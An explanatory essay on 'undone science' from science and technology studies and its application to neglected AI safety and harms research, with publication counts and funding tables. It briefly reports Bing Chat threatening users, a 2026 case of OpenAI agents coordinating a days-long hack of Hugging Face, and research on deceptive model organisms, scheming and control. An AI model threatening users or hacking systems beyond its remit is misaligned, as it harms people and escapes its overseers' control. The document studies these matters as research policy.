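# Undone science and neglected research on AI safety and harms

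## What is undone science, and where does the idea come from?

Undone science is research that social movements or other civil society groups consider broadly useful but that is unfunded, unfinished or largely ignored by scientists. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how institutions, money and politics shape research. For example, people living beside an oil refinery may suspect that the fumes make them ill, but find few studies of people who breathe such air. No rule forbids these studies, but nobody who could fund them has chosen to.

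The standard definition comes from *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), an article that went online in 2009 and brought together four separate pieces of fieldwork. Under this definition, a gap in knowledge normally counts as undone science because a movement or civil society group has pointed to it. Calling a topic undone science means that some group wants the research and has not got it. The research might not be worth its cost or confirm what the group suspects.

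### Who said it first

Credit for the concept usually goes to David Hess, a scholar of science and technology studies, and the 2007 book *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*. The P2P Foundation's wiki entry *Undone Science* credits Hess and the book, and quotes Brian Martin's review, which puts undone science at the core of the book's argument. Frickel and colleagues also draw on the book, which dealt with missing knowledge that could have helped a movement confront an industrial or political elite.

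The phrase itself is older. Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, including Martin, applied it in *Science Studies and Activism* (2002) to socially relevant research areas that scientists understudy, "often because there is no group with both money and interest in them". On the web page *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, Hess lists the 2002 paper as the first discussion of the concept. The co-authors had presented an earlier version in Vienna in September 2000. On the causes of undone science, they cite a text that Hess put online in 2001 and later turned into the opening of the 2007 book. So the idea was probably circulating among them for a year or two before it reached print.

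The 2002 paper asked STS scholars to study options nobody had considered as well as existing controversies. Its most concrete example is green chemistry. Chemists could replace some hazardous solvents with water, and a newer process for making ibuprofen avoids producing formaldehyde and cyanide. Yet the industry was changing more slowly than its technology and finances allowed, in part because almost nobody outside a tiny community of chemists knew what was possible. The other two examples, alternative cancer treatments and nonviolent national defence, are much more contentious, and the paper acknowledged that choosing such topics takes partisan judgement.

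The subject is older than the phrase "undone science". Frickel and colleagues find precedents in Marx's critique of political economy, in feminist studies of science and in histories of military and industrial funding. *Symposium*, a discussion of ignorance in reproductive biomedicine, dates the study of undone science to the 1970s and 1980s, so it must be referring to this wider body of work.

### Why some research stays undone

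The causal argument is that elites set the agendas for both public and private research funding, and that research depends more on this funding as it becomes more complex, more reliant on technology and more expensive. Knowledge therefore tends to follow the cultural assumptions and material interests of privileged groups. When a movement that challenges one of those groups looks for evidence, it finds that nobody has produced it.

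Frickel and colleagues add that this is "only a tendency" and list factors that can counteract it. Funders vary, so one may pay for what another refuses. Elites disagree with each other, and movement organisations differ among themselves. Scientists keep some autonomy from their funders, and a few projects are cheap enough to finish without an outside grant. Even when the work is finished, results that challenge the dominant networks in a field may carry a stigma and damage the reputations of the scientists who produced them.

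Research can also go undone without anyone opposing it. Woodhouse and colleagues mention cultural blinders, the exclusion of affected people from science policy, and the momentum of existing research programmes. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, a study of civil society's role in steering technology, gives the example of rare diseases, which mainstream medicine neglected for a long time until patient associations drew attention to them. The general reasons it gives for missing research include high cost and lack of profit. Habits inside the laboratory also help keep research undone. *Invisibilizing politics*, an ethnography of environmental scientists, describes leaders who repeatedly justify dropping unfinished projects and staff who come to accept that unfunded research should stay undone.

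The argument is hard to test because it describes a tendency and lists exceptions, so no single counterexample can refute it. A real test would compare many topics, some that suit elite interests and some that do not, and count the research on each. The four case studies do not make this comparison. A deeper problem, which Woodhouse and colleagues had already conceded, is that there is no agreed measure of the right balance among research goals, so a charge of imbalance can never be conclusive. They answered that some mismatches are stark enough to argue from anyway, such as the one between the research agenda of rich countries and the development needs of poor ones. That seems right for the stark cases, but it does not help much with the others.

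### Gaps worth filling and gaps worth leaving

Frickel and colleagues borrow three terms from the sociologist Matthias Gross to place undone science among other kinds of ignorance. Nonknowledge is a known gap that people consider worth filling. Negative knowledge is knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing. Nescience is ignorance that nobody is aware of until a surprise reveals it.

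Undone science excludes nescience, meaning questions that have occurred to no one, because a group cannot demand research on them. Wehling (2021), in *Why Science Does Not Know*, a history of the study of scientific ignorance, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons. Industry began mass-producing them in the 1930s after some risk assessment, but scientists in the relevant fields did not consider that these very stable chemicals might rise to the stratosphere, break up there and destroy ozone, and no campaigners were asking for research on that possibility. Hess's chapter *Undone science and social movements* (2015) accordingly classes undone science as a known unknown.

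Whether a gap counts as nonknowledge or negative knowledge depends on who is judging it. A minority of campaigners see the question of whether pollutants cause breast cancer as nonknowledge, an obvious gap that somebody ought to fill. Most breast cancer advocates and the dominant research networks may see it as negative knowledge, a poor use of money that could go to genetics. Both camps can agree on how many studies exist and still disagree about whether anything is missing. A count of papers therefore cannot show by itself that science is undone, because calling it undone also implies that the work deserves doing.

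### Missing research and manufactured doubt

Wehling treats undone science and agnotology, the study of how societies produce ignorance, as separate research programmes. One well-known strand of agnotology concerns industries that pay for contrarian studies to create public controversy and make scientists appear divided. Undone science, by contrast, is research that is missing, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

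The boundary is not entirely sharp. Agnotology also covers trade secrets and classified research, where somebody holds the knowledge and keeps it from others. Croissant, in *Agnotology*, proposes intentionality as one of several properties for comparing cases, and notes that not all problems of ignorance are problems of absent knowledge. The two can also occur together. According to *Symposium*, gaps in the research on a technology's risks often exist alongside a much larger body of industry-funded research that supports its safety. Someone searching the literature will then find many papers and may not notice that nobody has studied the question at issue.

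### The bucket and the canister

The clearest of the four cases concerns air near refineries and chemical plants. Gwen Ottinger, who has a background in engineering, was a technical volunteer with two environmental groups, Communities for a Better Environment in Oakland and the Louisiana Bucket Brigade in New Orleans. Ottinger spent ten hours a week with each group, over two years between 2001 and 2003, and also interviewed thirteen activists and residents in California and more than forty activists, regulators and industry representatives in Louisiana.

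The "bucket" is a cheap air sampler that a California engineering firm designed in 1994. A resident who smells something foul or sees a plant flaring can use it to take an air sample over a few minutes. Regulators and companies use steel canisters, which they fill over twenty-four hours every sixth day when they want a broad picture of air quality. Laboratories analyze both kinds of sample with the same federally specified method.

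Louisiana sets legal limits for individual chemicals as averages over eight hours or a year. In 2001 the Bucket Brigade announced that a sample taken near the Orion refinery in New Sarpy showed benzene at 29 times the legal limit. In 2002 Jim Hazlett of the state's Department of Environmental Quality objected to claims of this kind, saying that nobody can apply bucket data to such a standard.

Suppose a plume at 29 times the limit lasts five minutes and the air is otherwise clean. The average over eight hours (480 minutes) is 29 × 5 ÷ 480, or about 0.3 of the limit. The plume would have to last about 17 minutes to break an eight-hour limit, and roughly 302 hours in the year to break an annual one. Hazlett was therefore right that a few minutes of air cannot establish a breach. But the official method is just as poorly suited to answering the residents' question. A twenty-four-hour canister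 records about a tenth of the limit if the plume comes on a sampling day, and nothing if it comes on one of the five days in between.

The residents wanted to know whether short peaks harm people's health or only the long-run average matters. That medical question underlies the dispute, and writing the limit as an average assumes that only the average matters.

Frickel and colleagues conclude that standards can both help and hinder activists. The shared laboratory method helped get the bucket data considered. It allowed a laboratory of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to check the device early on, after which activists could call it "EPA-approved" and rebut the charge that the bucket itself had contaminated the samples. In Norco, Louisiana, where residents had documented very high concentrations, Shell Chemical began its own extensive monitoring programme in 2002. But the averaging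 rule gave officials a reason to dismiss the same data. Shell's programme was also designed to measure long-term averages, so although it produced rare data about a neighbourhood next to a plant, it did not show peak concentrations.

### When more research is the wrong thing to ask for

Jeff Howard's case concerns a proposal from the early 1990s to phase out most industrial uses of chlorine. He interviewed 27 people, including regulators in the United States and Canada, campaigners and industrial chemists, and analysed documents from every side. The dispute centred on the Great Lakes, where scientists had documented harm from persistent chlorinated pollutants. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, wanted governments to treat chlorinated chemicals as a class and presume them dangerous. Industry and the regulators held to the existing rule, under which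 the public has to prove harm one substance at a time.

Howard finds that each approach to regulation includes, or would include, some research and leaves out other research.

| Approach | Research done or proposed | Counterpart left undone | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (the existing rule) | Government picks out unsafe chlorinated chemicals ad hoc | A systematic search for all the unsafe ones | No, according to critics: too many substances, too few means |
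| Risk (the existing rule) | Industry systematically develops chlorine chemicals | Systematic development of chlorine-free alternatives | Technically yes, but few chemists and little money |
| Precaution (the challengers' rule) | Industry systematically develops chlorine-free alternatives | Case-by-case proof that particular chlorinated chemicals are essential and safe | Yes: a short list, which industry could afford to test |

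The first row introduces undoable science, which is research that people call for but nobody can carry out with the available means and resources. Chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products number in the tens and perhaps hundreds of thousands, and they interact with one another and with living things. If the critics are right that no programme could ever screen them all, then campaigners who demand more testing of individual chemicals help sustain the system they object to, because their demand implies that enough testing would eventually make it work. A group can therefore identify a real gap in research and still be wrong to ask for more research as the remedy.

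The second row is closer to the ordinary sense of the term. Chemists could have developed more alternatives to chlorine, but a century of investment went into chlorine instead. Howard adds that such omissions can stay invisible until a challenger describes them, which is a little hard to square with a definition that relies on movements to identify undone science. The challengers lost, and the commission and Greenpeace stopped promoting the phase-out in the mid-1990s. All twelve substances in a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants were chlorinated, but negotiators had chosen each on its own well-documented record.

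### Movements that defer, and movements that obstruct

In the first two cases citizens face industry and the state, but Sahra Gibbon's case does not follow that pattern. Gibbon did fieldwork at a leading British breast cancer research charity from 1999 to 2001 and again in 2005 and 2006, with more than 45 in-depth interviews and five focus groups. Despite decades of activism around the disease, very few of the charity's supporters pressed for neglected research, including research on environmental causes. Most saw their role as raising money for basic genetic research and felt it would be wrong to go "stepping on the toes of the scientists". A few wanted scientific training so that experts could not dismiss them, but others feared that giving patients a say would lower the standard of the work.

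So a movement can help keep a topic marginal simply by trusting the experts it funds. Nobody can therefore infer what "civil society" wants from its largest organisation alone. Gibbon also thought change might come from within science, since geneticists had begun to study how genes and environment interact. That work might bring in some of the neglected questions without any campaign.

In 2002 and 2003, Joanna Kempner and colleagues held ten pilot and 41 full telephone interviews about "forbidden knowledge", which is work that scientists avoid because it seems taboo or too contentious. They spoke to researchers at prestigious American universities, in fields from microbiology to the study of drugs and alcohol. Formal bans explained some of the avoidance, but more often the researchers had learned an unwritten rule by watching a colleague get into trouble. Some told of razor blades in envelopes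 from animal rights activists, and one worked only with animals such as mice and fruit flies to "lunatic-proof my life as much as possible". Alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, but said such trials were off limits because Alcoholics Anonymous had succeeded in defining treatment as lifelong abstinence. Others avoided studying needle exchanges and free condoms in schools because they feared the groups that oppose them.

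These are scientists' own accounts of their critics, and Kempner's team chose the fields to show the range of such experiences, not how common they are. Still, the interviews complicate the causal argument, because the pressure came from outside the elite and worked without any change in funding. Frickel and colleagues say this pressure may give groups without power a voice in research that they would not otherwise have, but its chilling effect happens in private, often through fear and without public debate.

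### What the four cases leave open

Frickel and colleagues say their study cannot settle whether its findings hold across scientific fields. Three of the four cases concern health and the environment, where movements have often run into missing research. They also brought the projects together because undone science had come up in each, so the set cannot show how often research agendas serve the public well enough. They call for systematic comparison across universities, government, industry and communities, and for more work on when scientists censor themselves. For now, the cases are good evidence that these mechanisms exist but give little indication of how much research they suppress.

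Hess returned to the concept in a 2016 book of theory, *Undone Science*, which defines it as a systematically produced absence of knowledge that mobilised publics regard as potentially valuable for achieving their goals. This is a looser standard than broad social benefit, since a movement's goals can differ from the public interest. However, *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (Hess, 2022), a study of American opposition to wireless electricity meters, reserves the term for cases where people mobilise in the public interest and find little research that could have supported their concerns.

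The book's main addition is a typology of four kinds of movement for industrial change, each of which, Hess argues, has its own kind of undone science. *Science as Social Struggle*, Raza's review of the book, gives examples. Movements against an industrial process, such as those over nuclear waste, need research on hazards, and the chlorine campaign would belong with them. Movements for alternative technologies include those for public transport. A third kind wants organisations that answer to their members, such as credit unions, and a fourth wants fairer access to goods, which covers affordable housing and also investment in under-researched diseases. Hess places these movements in the context of two opposing long-run trends since the 1980s: looser regulation of industry, and "epistemic modernization", in which scientists open their agendas to the concerns of movements and the public.

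Raza admires much of this but objects that the book has no theory of capitalism and treats the pursuit of profit as background, when in Raza's view it is the reason unprofitable questions are neglected. The objection is partly right about chlorine, where a century of investment determined which chemistry exists, but the pursuit of profit does not explain why the alcohol researchers never ran their trials.

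## Who has applied the idea to AI, and how well does it fit?

The original case studies were not about computing, and few writers on AI have used the term "undone science" since. Dawn Nafus, an anthropologist at the chip-maker Intel, used it in *Exploration or Algorithm?* (2018) to ask what knowledge people fail to create because algorithms keep them thinking about automation.

The argument starts from the cost of building AI systems. An algorithm that detects disturbed sleep, for example, needs sensors, processors and layers of software. Such a system is only worth building if a machine will have to make the same distinction repeatedly, and a firm that picks a useless distinction can lose a lot of money. Developers therefore want to decide early what the data mean, and they drop other interpretations, some of which would have helped people immediately.

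Nafus gives two examples of projects that could have ended in an algorithm but did not. One was a pilot study with the Atlas of Caregiving, a nonprofit project, in which people who look after relatives examined data about their own lives. One carer decided to hire someone for the nights after seeing her sleep records. Another used a graph of background noise to confirm how badly nearby building work affected her mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Some participants got no practical value from the data. A map that participants drew by hand, showing who in the family looked after whom, affected them most. Some stakeholders wanted to go on to develop an algorithm that would infer when stress was building up, but a carer doesn't need continuous monitoring if she only has to discover once that she needs help at night.

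The other project, with environmental justice groups in the San Francisco Bay Area, combined readings from air monitors with data from wearable sensors. Its ten participants produced 1.2 million data points. The researchers and participants went through the data together and found moments when leaving the polluted area seemed to improve blood oxygen. They also wondered why heart rate jumped at the same time of day. The cause might have been pollution or an infuriating television programme, and a data scientist working alone could not have told which.

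Ten people are too few to establish a health effect, and Nafus does not claim otherwise. The pilots show that open exploration can be useful, but not that building an algorithm would have crowded it out, because neither project built one. Nafus is more persuasive about timing. She agrees with the many ethics statements in 2017 that called for the people affected by algorithms to have a say in their design, but points out that by the design stage developers have usually fixed their categories and spent much of the money. The public can then ask for face recognition that works on more faces, but it is too late to ask what else the data might be good for.

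### A wider meaning for computer science

The term has its own conference, Undone Computer Science, which met in Nantes in February 2024 and in Luxembourg in March 2026. The conference's *Programme* for 2024 listed 23 accepted talks, on subjects from a minimal computer for everyone to the ways computer science hinders climate research.

Enguehard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Naibo (2026), in *What is ‘undone computer science’?*, introduce a special issue of *Philosophia Scientiæ* on the conference's theme. They quote the 2010 definition and deliberately extend it to gaps that computer scientists notice in their own field. Colleagues often dismiss such questions as work for philosophers or sociologists, so people discuss them only in conference corridors.

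The wider meaning also covers gaps that nobody intended. Enguehard and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's argument that the available hardware can determine which research ideas succeed. Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games long before anyone showed how well they suited deep learning, the method behind most current AI. One article in the special issue argues for "shallow learning", which needs far less data and computing power. Its example is a program in which users themselves match gestures to sounds and come to understand the model by interacting with it.

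The organisers of Undone Computer Science loosened the wording further for the 2026 meeting. Their *Programme and registration* notice describes neglected research as work "found worthy of exploration by some", a test that a topic could meet with only a few supporters.

The Undone Computer Science conference had a session on AI in 2026. Its *First Call for Contributions* named AI ethics as a "striking example", partly because critics had complained of corporate influence in that field. According to the *Conference programme*, Ismail Harrando and Alexander Kindel spoke on model validation as undone science. The committee also accepted a paper by Shlomi Hod and colleagues on blind spots in AI governance that come from self-reporting, but it was not presented. No title on the programme mentions AI safety, alignment or catastrophic risk. There seems to be little overlap between the people who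 use the term "undone science" and those who work on these risks.

### Savings that lead to more use

Two of the papers accepted for 2026 concern rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to more consumption. If AI route planning cuts the fuel used per parcel by 10%, but cheaper delivery leads people to order 20% more parcels, total fuel use rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Economists call the effect indirect when people spend the savings on something else, such as flights.

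Lacroux, Bugeau and Ligozat (2026), in *The indirect rebound effects of AI as undone science*, apply the term explicitly and attribute the lack of research to two structural causes. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) also observe that much of the debate about AI and the environment has focused on direct effects, such as data centres' energy and water use, and has left out significant indirect ones. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, finds that research on AI's systemic environmental effects is limited and mostly conceptual. Of those few studies, 31% deal with rebound, so researchers have considered the idea but done little to measure it.

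It is less clear that anyone's power explains the gap. Companies that sell efficiency have no obvious reason to pay for research that might undermine their claims. But Enguehard and colleagues also cite Florence Maraninchi, who finds a promise built into the design of computer systems that resources will grow as needed. Such a design habit could keep a question off the research agenda even without commercial influence.

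### The same complaint in other words

Most people who make this kind of argument about AI do not use the term "undone science". In 2023, companies were investing in technical AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and governments were starting to fund safety too. That year, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, that the technical agenda was too narrow and that research also had to cover the people and institutions around a system.

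*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) discusses AI as a tool of science and warns of "the capture of the scientific agenda". Its main example is Genesis, a US government programme for AI-driven science whose priorities leave out climate research. The essay attributes the omission to an administration that had downgraded climate work generally. If most science comes to depend on such infrastructure, work outside its agenda will be slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if no one bans it.

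This is very close to the 2010 causal argument, but it is a forecast. Also, a climate scientist whom one government refuses to fund may still find money elsewhere.

### Can any unasked question count?

The original concept of "undone science" is narrower than the conference's loose wording. That wording is open to the objection that a term covering every unstudied question is useless, since there are infinitely many such questions and most are not worth studying.

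The 2010 definition and the accompanying argument about power can be read as setting four conditions. Someone must be able to name the question, a movement or civil society group must be asking for the research, the group must claim that the public would benefit, and the gap must be connected to somebody's power, such as control over funds or data. Frickel and colleagues do not offer a checklist, and the condition about power comes from their explanation of why research stays undone.

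Microsoft's handling of Bing Chat is a useful test of how well the idea fits AI. The company released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, in February 2023, and it sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, to the dismay of many AI researchers.

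| Gap | Nameable question? | Who is asking? | Claimed public benefit | Connection with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open exploration of personal and air-quality data | Only loosely, as questions emerge along the way | An Intel researcher, with nonprofit and environmental groups as partners | Better care, and clues about pollution | Money goes to systems that automate |
| AI's rebound effects | Yes | Mainly researchers | A truer account of AI's environmental cost | Plausible but not shown |
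| Why Bing Chat threatened users | Yes | AI researchers | Avoiding the same failure in stronger systems | Microsoft controls the information |

None of the three examples clearly fits the definition of undone science. Bing Chat comes closest to meeting the criterion about power, but Microsoft may well have investigated the causes internally. That would make this withheld research rather than undone science, and an outsider cannot easily tell which it is.

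The other recurring weakness is the choice of group said to want the missing research. Enguehard and colleagues would include computer scientists who take a committed or even militant stand on neglected questions. But a researcher who calls a topic underfunded might receive a grant to study it, whereas people who live near a refinery don't get the grant when someone studies their air. The researcher may still be right, but a complaint from inside a field is weaker evidence of public demand than one from outside.

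Some gaps don't meet the power condition but still matter, and "neglected" describes them well. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people openly, while subtler biases in its associations persist and are harder to detect. Work on fairness also tends to reflect Western concerns with race and gender and to neglect caste in India, because of who does the research.

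### Critics who want different research

Critics of the AI research agenda disagree about what is missing. Some want more work on present harms such as discrimination, and others want more on catastrophes that more powerful systems might cause. Lazar and Nelson's editorial suggests that each side can regard the other's priorities as part of the problem.

Opponents of regulation tell both sides that there is too little evidence for their concerns. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. They also quote members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024 on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Both sides could therefore be right that research is missing.

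Some sceptics would not want research on AI catastrophes at all. In the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. For them such a forecast is close to negative knowledge, meaning knowledge considered not worth pursuing. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that AGI has no scientifically grounded definition and that developers define intelligence to suit their benchmarks or sales.

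That complaint is fair for a question like "how dangerous is AGI?", which may be too vague to meet even the first condition, but it does not apply to narrower questions, such as whether a particular model will hide information from its operators. A lack of past disasters also does not show that research can wait. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights had helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

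As in the breast cancer case, the concept of undone science can describe the dispute between the two camps but cannot settle it. Deciding whether the next grant should fund research on discrimination or on catastrophe requires judging how likely and how bad each harm is, and how much the research would help.

### Research as a reason to wait

A company that expects regulation has good reason to agree that more research is needed, so anyone who points out undone science risks giving companies an excuse to delay regulation. Campaigners against chlorine ran the same risk when they asked for more tests of individual chemicals.

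Casper and colleagues discuss undone science without using the term. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require labels now, because labels produce information.

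They propose fifteen such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Another is regular reporting on how people use a system after its release and what effects it has. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the European Union required this reporting in February 2025.

Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down their products' dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can be used as evidence in court. Some knowledge about AI products may be missing for this reason. A legal duty to document risks would change companies' incentives.

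Casper and colleagues expect critics to object that the measures are a burden and that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Their answer to the first objection is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed publicly to some of the most demanding measures. Their answer to the second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. The second answer is better. On the burden, they call the downside of registration "practically negligible" without measuring it, and a full risk assessment by an outside body takes much more work than a nutrition label.

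The measures are also only a partial remedy for undone science, because most of them make developers record and disclose information. A ten-year study of how chatbots affect teenagers, for example, would still need funding. The public AI institutes on the list could do some of this research if governments paid for it.

It helps to ask what evidence would satisfy the people calling for more research. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, for setting milestones so vague that nobody could tell when policymakers had reached them. They also report that five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Those affiliations do not make the article's argument wrong. Still, a group that wants research and not delay should say which findings would justify which action, and what should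 happen in the meantime.

### Campaigns for less research

People who campaign to pause or ban the development of advanced AI want to stop some research. Enguehard and colleagues acknowledge in a note that protest movements may try to prevent research, and the call for the 2026 conference invited talks on the subject.

The best-known early example is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. In Gross's terms, the letter treated knowledge of how to build stronger systems as negative knowledge, at least temporarily, and knowledge of how to make them safe as nonknowledge.

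The two are hard to separate in practice. Researchers can't test how a more capable model behaves until someone trains one, so a pause would also leave some safety research undone. Campaigners for a pause can reply that nobody needs to study the dangers of a system that doesn't exist.

Campaigners for a pause have to argue in public, where the people who want to do the research can answer them, whereas the self-censorship described in the forbidden-knowledge interviews happened in private.

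## Which safety and harms questions get little research, and is industry the reason?

Several teams have looked for gaps in AI research by counting published papers by topic. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the team classed 1,178 of them, about 12.5%, as work on safety and reliability, which covers any research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more dependable.

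A share like this cannot prove neglect, because nobody knows what the right share would be. The share can also fall while the research grows, as it would if safety papers doubled while all papers tripled. Comparing companies with universities is more useful. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', after credit for joint papers was divided.

### Before and after release

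The bigger difference between companies and universities is in what they study. Companies increasingly concentrate on pre-deployment research, which means training a model to behave well and testing it before release. Universities do most of the research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model that screens job applicants treats racial groups differently.

Post-deployment research, which studies AI products already in use, is scarce at both universities and companies. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest high-stakes uses or harms, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". About 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers matched.

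| Subject of the keyword search | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
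| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

The last column only partly fits the idea that companies avoid questions that threaten their sales, which would make the ratio highest for those questions. Companies publish almost as much as universities on hallucinations and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and far less on misinformation, which often harms people who are not customers. But the ratio for persuasion, flattery and addictive features is close to the overall one, although a company that profits from keeping people engaged has an obvious reason not to study them. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, since two more company papers would have lowered that ratio to 2.

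The clearest gap, shared by companies and universities, is research on addiction to chatbots and the relationships people form with them. None of the 22 papers on persuasion and related subjects dealt with either topic, even though lawsuits were already accusing Character.AI, a chatbot company, of designing addictive bots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Researchers have since begun to fill this gap. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) point to a recent rise in studies with human participants, including large experiments on emotional reliance and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

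The count probably understates the existing work, because a keyword search misses papers that describe the same harm in other words. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its risks.

### Catastrophe and race

A later and much larger count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered the 1,213 papers on AI ethics.

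Almost three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers were about one of three topics: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control (limiting the damage that a misbehaving model could do).

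Silva is too narrow in describing these 28 papers as the field's research on catastrophic risk, because each paper received only one main topic, and some people study interpretability because they hope to detect a dangerous model. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, accounts for another 113 papers, and including them would raise the share to 6.5%. Much of the field also developed outside universities, and its researchers do not always submit their work to conferences. Even so, one paper on biological risk in six years is very little, given that help with biological weapons is a reason to trigger safeguards under leading developers' own safety policies.

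Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the sorting rules put most research on social bias under ethics, as Silva acknowledges. The ethics category contains 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, but only 77 papers in the whole collection name Black communities.

Two findings depend less on how the papers were sorted. None of the 91 safety papers that evaluated models for harm and trustworthiness treated race as a substantial subject, although the definition of that topic includes biased outputs. Several other papers found that toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English. These filters are safety measures, but the papers describe the harm as an ethics problem.

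People who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about discrimination can both find their subject missing from mainstream safety research, most of which needs only a model and an automated test. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system.

### Topics that companies had little reason to fund

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to predict which research gaps would last. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability. For each topic, they asked whether research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Companies have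 an incentive to work on human feedback because the same training that makes a chatbot less offensive also makes it more helpful.

They expected three topics to stay neglected without outside money. The first was "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. A company that demonstrates deception in its own models may invite regulation, and a court could treat its knowledge of the danger as evidence of negligence. The second was the safety of interacting AI systems, where it may be unclear which developer to blame for a failure. The third was safety by design, which looks for alternatives to today's methods in order to provide stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs. This work is slow and unlikely to improve current products.

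The company papers included one on model organisms, none on interacting systems and two on safety by design. However, Delaney and colleagues noted that DeepMind was doing relevant work on interacting systems that their search had missed. Anthropic researchers had also pioneered research on model organisms, despite the incentives against it. Commercial incentives make some research less likely, but a company may still do it if its staff care about the question.

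These gaps have narrowed unevenly. Between 2020 and 2025, the conferences that Silva examined accepted 37 papers on agent foundations (a mathematical approach within safety by design), 19 on interacting systems and only three on model organisms. These counts include papers from any institution, so they do not show whether the companies changed what they research.

Companies now have a stronger reason to study interacting systems. In 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that lasted several days. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped conduct an independent investigation. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its grantmakers had recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. Redwood also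 pioneered research on control, a topic on which Delaney's team had found no company papers. Outside funders can therefore support research on a topic before companies have published much on it.

### How much money goes to safety

Published figures on safety funding count different things. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives one developer's estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers private investment in AI, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta report in their filings.

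| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Grants for technical safety, security and building up the field, so not only research |
| Manifund | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | The sum of 13 funders' expected grants, including Coefficient Giving's, with some double counting |
| Manifund | Over £27 million | The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which pools money from companies and philanthropists |
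| EconoTimes | About 6% | Safety's share of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, 13–20 July 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | $285.9 billion in 2025 | Private investment in AI in the United States |
| AIAIAI.FYI | $376.1 billion in 2025, $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | All capital spending by four companies, not only for AI |

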